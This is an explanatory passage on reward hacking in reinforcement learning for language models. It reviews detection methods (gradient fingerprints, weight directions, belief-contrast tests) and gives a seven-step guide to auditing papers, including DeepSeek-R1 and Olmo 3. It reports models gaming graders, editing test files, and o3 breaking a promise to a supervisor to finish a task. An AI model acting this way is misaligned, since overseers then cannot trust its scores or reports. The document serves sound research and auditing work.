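Wang and colleagues look for hacks in the model's gradients instead. For each response, they compute how a small set of added weights in five layers would have to change to make that response more likely, then compress the result into a short vector called a "fingerprint". A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, the reviewers were strong language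 models.

Gradients are part of the training record, so they can't show which group is which without the inspected examples. Using both, the method reached an F1 of around 80 percent on programming and logic problems. GPT-5 provided the labels for the logic problems, so the score on those problems measures agreement with another model.

The method fails when hacks make up more than 90 percent of responses, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. Very rare hacks could cause the same problem. Any detector's flags are also less reliable when hacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest responses. If half of 1,000 responses are hacks, it flags 400 hacks and 50 honest responses, for an F1 of 0.84. If only 20 are hacks, it flags 16 of them and 98 honest responses, for an F1 of 0.24. An F1 measured when hacking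 is common is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform when hacking first appears.

Using the fingerprints to filter responses helped modestly. The researchers stopped training early, sampled new responses, discarded suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In mathematics, accuracy under the stricter score rose from 30.5 to 37.1 percent, compared with 35.0 percent using TRACE as the filter and 32.0 percent using random selection. In programming, it rose from 19.6 to 23.3 percent, while the other two filters made the model worse.

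In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examine the model's weights. They take the total change, $W_t - W_0$, between the starting weights $W_0$ and the weights $W_t$ at a later checkpoint. They find the main direction of this change using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by size, and then compare the main directions at updates 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the weights kept moving the same way, and 0 means the later direction is at right angles to the earlier one.

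In a run without a loophole, the average similarity was about 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network. In a run that learned to use leaked answers, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and below 0.1 in some layers. This preliminary workshop paper compares only one run of each kind and reports no threshold or detection accuracy. A run might also change direction for a good reason, for example because the model has finished learning the answer format and started on the mathematics. The limit on verifier feedback also applies here, since the weights are part of the record. A change of direction can suggest when to audit, but it isn't evidence of hacking by itself.

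The paper's remedy uses outside information from a short period of supervised training on clean data. The researchers find the main directions of the resulting weight change and restrict reinforcement learning to them. The table shows the true reward on problems without the leak.

| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
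| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Restricted to 1 clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 updates, but its true reward later fell to zero. The restriction prevented this collapse but raised the highest true reward only slightly. Deng and colleagues did not compare clean directions with an equal number of random ones, so part of the benefit may come from limiting how much the model can change.

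### Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader

These methods all look for hacks that have already happened. A policy that seeks high reward from its grader may produce no hacks as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore changes what the model believes about the grader and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers a certain coding style $f$ and that the developer prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

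$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ belongs to the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$, and $R_2$ to the other copy. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents must set the two parties against each other because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it, and then follow it for their sake.

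To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader. The method has no accuracy figure like F1.

In a test of honesty, OpenAI's o3 promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed it to finish the task. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise in 87 percent of cases. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so in 9 percent. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In coding style, the model's choices between users, leadership and EU law changed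 comparatively little, so its growing preference for the grader was not part of a general change.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack by editing test files. The documents didn't mention this exploit. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

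A model can therefore score high without any visible exploit. It may behave well only because it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour, and it could act differently if that belief changed. A low score doesn't rule out hacking, because a model may have picked up a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the grader. The model may also fail to recall the documents during the task, which the researchers suspect is more likely in complex environments. They had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times to get reliable results, so a low score on a new model could mean that the procedure didn't work.

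## How to read a paper for signs of reward hacking

Most papers on training language models with reinforcement learning report a reward curve and a table of benchmark scores, but neither alone shows whether the model hacked its reward. A reader without access to the model can still narrow down the possibilities by reading the paper in seven steps, from the definition of the reward to the sample responses.

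### Step 1: write out the whole reward

The reward that a paper describes in its introduction is often only one term of the reward used in training. A reader usually has to piece together the rest from the section on reward design, the hyperparameter table and the released code. The result might look like this:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w_f\, r_{\text{format}} - w_L L - \beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

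Here $L$ is the response length, $w_f$ and $w_L$ are weights, and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the estimated divergence. For each term, the reader should ask how the policy could improve it without doing the task better. If the paper leaves out the weights, the reader can't tell how much of a rise in total reward came from the task.

The description should also cover the verifier or judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that changing only the answer-extraction method can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. They recommend reporting the verifier's version and settings, and both of its error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. *Gaia2*, by Froger and colleagues, comes close to this standard. It names the judge model and its temperature, and reports that the whole checker agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 agent runs and accepted 95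 percent of the successful ones. If a paper gives no error rates, readers can't tell how accurate the verifier is, even in mathematics.

### Step 2: list what the policy can reach before scoring

For a single written answer, the list contains only the text that the verifier or judge reads. For an agent, it may include test files, the repository's history, installed packages, the internet, the timer and the process that runs the tests. This information is usually in the section on environments or an appendix on infrastructure.

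A sandbox protects the outside world but may still contain the grader, so mentioning one doesn't rule out tampering. A statement that the developers restore the test files before scoring, or run the grader in a separate process, is more informative. If an agent paper has no such statement, tampering remains possible. The omission matters much less in a paper on single-response mathematics.

### Step 3: note the sampling settings and the KL penalty

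Sampling settings are usually in a hyperparameter table near the end of the paper. The important ones are the number of rollouts per prompt, the temperature, any top-$k$ or top-$p$ cut-off, the maximum length and what happens to responses that reach it. If the paper doesn't explain how it scores truncated responses, part of a rise in reward could come from the policy learning to finish within the length limit.

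To interpret the weight on a KL penalty, a reader also needs to know the estimator, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and the reference policy, including any resets. An unreported weight isn't necessarily zero, because training libraries have their own defaults. The released configuration file is the best place to check.

### Step 4: compare the reward with a score not used in training

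The most useful figure shows the training reward and an independent evaluation score for the same checkpoints. It is usually in a section on training dynamics or in the appendix. The reward curve alone shows only that the policy learned to raise its proxy reward. If a paper reports only final benchmark scores, an earlier peak may not be visible.

Response length, KL divergence and entropy help interpret a gap between the two curves. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. It falls as the policy becomes more certain, whether or not the policy is right, and Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training.

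Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent. Their average accuracy still stayed flat or rose. Results for individual problems would reveal such a loss.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a paper describes training a coding model with GRPO, where a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests shown in the prompt. The developers subtract a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 from the reward, but the paper doesn't specify whether the plotted reward includes this penalty. They also run hidden tests on the same 500 problems, with one response per problem.

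| Invented result | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Share of responses that pass the hidden tests | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Average length (tokens) | 600 | 1,900 |
| Reported KL per response (nats) | 0 | −35 |

The reward rose by 39 points, but the score on the hidden tests changed by somewhere between about −3 and +9 points, allowing for chance. A real improvement therefore doesn't explain the full rise in reward. Memorized correct solutions don't explain it either, because they would also pass the hidden tests.

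A KL this far below zero points to the exploitable mismatch between sampler and penalty described earlier. If the plotted reward includes the penalty, a KL of −35 adds 0.35 to it, so the reward for passing tests is only 0.46. This 0.35 bonus would explain nearly the whole rise. It could also explain the growth in length, since longer responses get a larger bonus if most tokens add to it.

Three other explanations fit the first three rows, but each requires a separate bug to explain the negative KL. The policy may have learned to write special cases for the visible tests, or the reward may contain an undisclosed bonus for format or length. The results could also arise without any reward hacking, because the evaluation may have cut responses off at a lower limit than training did, leaving many correct programs incomplete when the hidden tests ran.

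The developers could distinguish between these explanations by drawing new responses from the final checkpoint with the sampling settings and length limit used in training, running both sets of tests on those same responses, and recording each reward term separately.

| Explanation | Expected pass rate on visible tests | Expected pass rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The negative KL inflated the reward | About 0.46 | About 0.41 |
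| The policy writes special cases for visible tests | About 0.81 | About 0.41 |
| The reward contains a format or length bonus | Well below 0.81, with the rest in the bonus | About 0.41 |
| The evaluation cut responses off | About 0.81 | Close to 0.81 |

A result between these values would suggest a combination of causes.

### Step 5: check that the final evaluator is independent

The evaluation section should name the judge or answer checker used for each benchmark, so that readers can compare its model family, prompt and test cases with those used in training. For example, if the training verifier and the benchmark use the same answer-extraction code, a policy that learns only the accepted format will score higher on both.

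Using a judge from another company helps less than it might seem. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such strongly correlated errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges also misled a benchmark judge from a different model family. A score based on human ratings, known facts or new test cases is therefore better evidence than a score from another model judge.

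Another useful check is to reword the responses and score them again. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rewording removed 43 percent of the reward gained by training against a process reward model, so wording accounted for much of the gain. If a paper doesn't identify its evaluator, a reader should give the evaluation little more weight than the training reward.

### Step 6: look for controls

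The main results table should compare the trained model with its starting checkpoint under the same prompt, length limit and number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Giving the trained model eight attempts and the starting checkpoint only one would therefore produce a large apparent gain even if training hadn't changed the model.

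Baselines can also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than the official releases or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. Better prompts, answer parsing or sampling settings could have produced the same gains without any training.

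The choice of checkpoint can also inflate a result. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a model with 50 percent accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If ten checkpoints all have that accuracy and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. A paper should explain how the checkpoint was chosen and also report the final checkpoint's score, since the best checkpoint may come from before the policy began to hack its reward.

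The last control replaces the reward with one that contains no information about correctness. Without this control, a benchmark gain is weak evidence that the model learned to do the task from the reward.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that many researchers use for such experiments. They trained it with GRPO for 300 updates and changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

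| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward can't be hacked, because no behaviour raises it. Yet training with one produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. If a paper reports a 21-point gain after training this model with a new reward, the gain is therefore little evidence that the reward worked.

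The effect depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with rewards based on correct answers, and most of the other non-Qwen models gained little or got worse with spurious rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards based on correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

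Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9 percent on those problems and 28.0 percent on the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90 percent or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The format reward no longer helped when the researchers withheld it from responses containing the word "python". Correct-answer rewards still worked under the same restriction, so the model must have learned something else from them as well.

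A random reward can strengthen a habit even though the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11 percent, so clipping can stop its probability from falling further but never from rising. For a rare token, clipping can stop both. Random updates therefore favour what the model already does often. In runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

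Later work disputes how much this explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the benchmark problems in pretraining. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. In a memorization test reported by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate the model's memorization shortcuts.

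Chen et al. (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more certain, but that greater certainty alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also argue that spurious rewards can help without contamination. They cite other experiments in which random rewards didn't help consistently and sometimes did harm. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved.

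The low baseline also complicates the result. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, which is close to the gain from random rewards.

Whichever explanation is right, a paper needs results from a second model family, a benchmark newer than the model, and a run with random or format-only rewards to show that its reward caused a gain. This evidence is often missing, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

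### Step 7: read the samples and the appendix

Sample responses can reveal an exploit that doesn't show up in any automatic score. Random samples from the final checkpoint are the most useful, followed by the responses with the highest rewards. Examples chosen to illustrate good behaviour are weak evidence of how common that behaviour is. Possible signs of reward hacking include text addressed to the grader, code that treats particular inputs differently, and reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer.

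The appendix may also describe exploits indirectly. A list of forbidden keywords, a filter for repeated text or an unexplained early stop may be a fix for a problem in an earlier run. Searching for "hack", "exploit", "collapse" and "filter" takes a few minutes. If a paper includes no samples from late in training, a reader can't rule out an exploit that both the training reward and the final evaluator accept.

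### Two reports compared

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature*, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from Ai2, both disclose a lot about how their models were trained. *DeepSeek-R1* covers both R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, and R1, which went through several training stages and also used reward models.

| | *DeepSeek-R1* | *Olmo 3* (reasoning models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics reward | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 | The same, using SymPy |
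| Code reward | Test cases | Test cases, with credit for the share passed or only for passing all |
| Reward for open-ended requests | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | A Qwen3 32B judge that gives a score from 0 to 1 |
| Other rewards | Format and use of the right language | Programs that check whether a response follows written constraints |
| KL penalty | k3 in the loss with a weight of 0.001, and a new reference every 400 updates | None |
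| Maximum response length | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 for R1-Zero | About 32,000 tokens |

For R1-Zero, the accuracy and format rewards are "combined with the same weight", so a curve of the total reward could rise substantially from better formatting alone. The main text instead plots accuracy on AIME 2024, which rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one attempt per problem. Majority voting over 16 attempts, reported separately, gave 86.7 percent. Because AIME answers are exact numbers, persuasive writing is unlikely to raise the score, so the increase is strong evidence of improvement. Part of the gain could still come from learning the format or from familiarity with the problems, so the paper's supplementary results on fresh test sets are important.

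R1-Zero's response length and accuracy both jumped at update 8,200. The DeepSeek-R1 paper explains that the developers raised the length limit at that point, so the jump is not a sign of an exploit. Because they reset the reference model about 25 times, a small reported KL would not show that R1-Zero had stayed close to its starting model.

R1's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". They used them in the final stage, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates. They write that more training with these models "may lead to reward hacking" and refer to a supplementary section that documents the problem.

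The evaluator is also least independent in the final stage. To train the helpfulness reward model, the developers had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses using the prompt format of the Arena-Hard benchmark. During the final stage, R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as the judge, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its accuracy on AIME rose by only 1.7 points.

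Some details make a simple exploit less likely. The benchmark's judge was GPT-4 rather than DeepSeek-V3, and the developers matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset. Scores on IF-Eval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions, also rose by 5.2 points. But the training labels and benchmark scores both come from language models and share a standard of quality. Blind human ratings and fact-checking would show how much of the gain matters to users.

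*Olmo 3* provides more evidence about what happened during training by plotting the rewards for individual domains and comparing them with benchmark scores. In a run trained only to follow constraints, higher scores on IFEval (also written IF-Eval) went with lower scores on AlpacaEval. This could mean that the policy learned to satisfy the checker at the expense of answer quality, or that it underwent ordinary forgetting, since nothing in that run rewarded good conversation.

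Training on a mixture of domains gave lower training rewards than training on one domain, but similar or better benchmark scores. The developers suggest that mixing may reduce over-optimization, "preventing some degree of reward-hacking". But a mixed run also has fewer prompts from each domain per update, so it may have learned each training set less thoroughly. To separate these explanations, it would help to compare the runs after equal numbers of prompts from a domain and to read the responses that earned rewards only in the single-domain run.

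The developers also write that removing the KL term "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training", but their single-domain results show that this isn't true for every choice of training data.

The evidence for better instruction following is stronger. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 12.3 points on IFEval during reinforcement learning and 13.3 points on IFBench, whose test constraints it had not seen in training. A model that had only learned tricks for the training constraints should have gained much less on the new ones. But both benchmarks check constraints with programs, so neither measures the quality of the rest of the answer. When the developers extended training of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 updates, its IFBench score rose by about 20 points while its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.

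To prepare several code datasets, the developers had a language model write both a solution and the tests for each problem. They kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80 percent of its tests, then deleted the tests it failed. If the solution was wrong, this could remove the tests that would have caught the mistake. An audit of accepted programs would show how often that happened.

### From symptom to cause

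No single symptom identifies an exploit, but each suggests where to look first.

| Symptom | Likely part of the pipeline | Innocent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while a stricter score stays flat or falls | Reward model, judge or verifier | The stricter scorer rejects correct answers or cuts them off |
| Wrong answers grow longer but correct ones don't | Policy update, if the loss divides by response length | The remaining unsolved problems need more reasoning |
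| Responses shrink to almost nothing while reward stays high | Judge that accepts near-empty answers | The tasks have short answers and need little reasoning |
| Reward jumps within a few updates | Rollout, if the policy has found a leaked answer or a way to change the grader | The developers changed the length limit, data or reward weights |
| Reported KL keeps falling below zero | KL penalty and sampler | Chance, if the values are tiny and the policy has barely moved |
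| Reported KL is small but behaviour has changed greatly | Reference policy, if the developers reset it | A small change in probabilities affects an important decision |
| Scores rise with model judges but not with human ratings or factual tests | Reward model or judge | Training aimed at style, and the ratings are too few to detect a gain |
| Scores rise on old benchmarks but not on new ones | Policy update, if it strengthens memorized answers | The new benchmark is much harder |
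| Entropy falls sharply | Policy update, if one exploit is replacing other responses | The policy has become reliable on most of the prompts |

### Wording the judgement

A paper shows reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while a trustworthy measure of the true reward stalled or fell, and the paper identifies the behaviour that earned the undeserved reward. The case is stronger if closing the loophole removes the gap between the two measures. Helff and colleagues' controlled experiment with train puzzles meets this standard.

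"Suggested" applies when hacking would explain a pattern but at least one other cause is plausible. The lower AlpacaEval scores in Olmo's constraint-only run are an example. The invented coding example also qualifies until the developers run the extra experiment.

"Not excluded" means that the paper lacks the information needed to decide, as with R1's gains on judged benchmarks. The label applies to many careful papers and isn't an accusation, because even a clean audit can rule out only exploits above a certain frequency.

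A model can get better at a task while also learning an exploit, so improvement and reward hacking should be judged separately. The conclusion should name the reward, the checkpoint and the outside measure. For Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a fair conclusion would be: "Reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to follow unfamiliar constraints, as measured by IFBench. The results don't rule out that the model also learned to exploit the constraint checker at the expense of answer quality."
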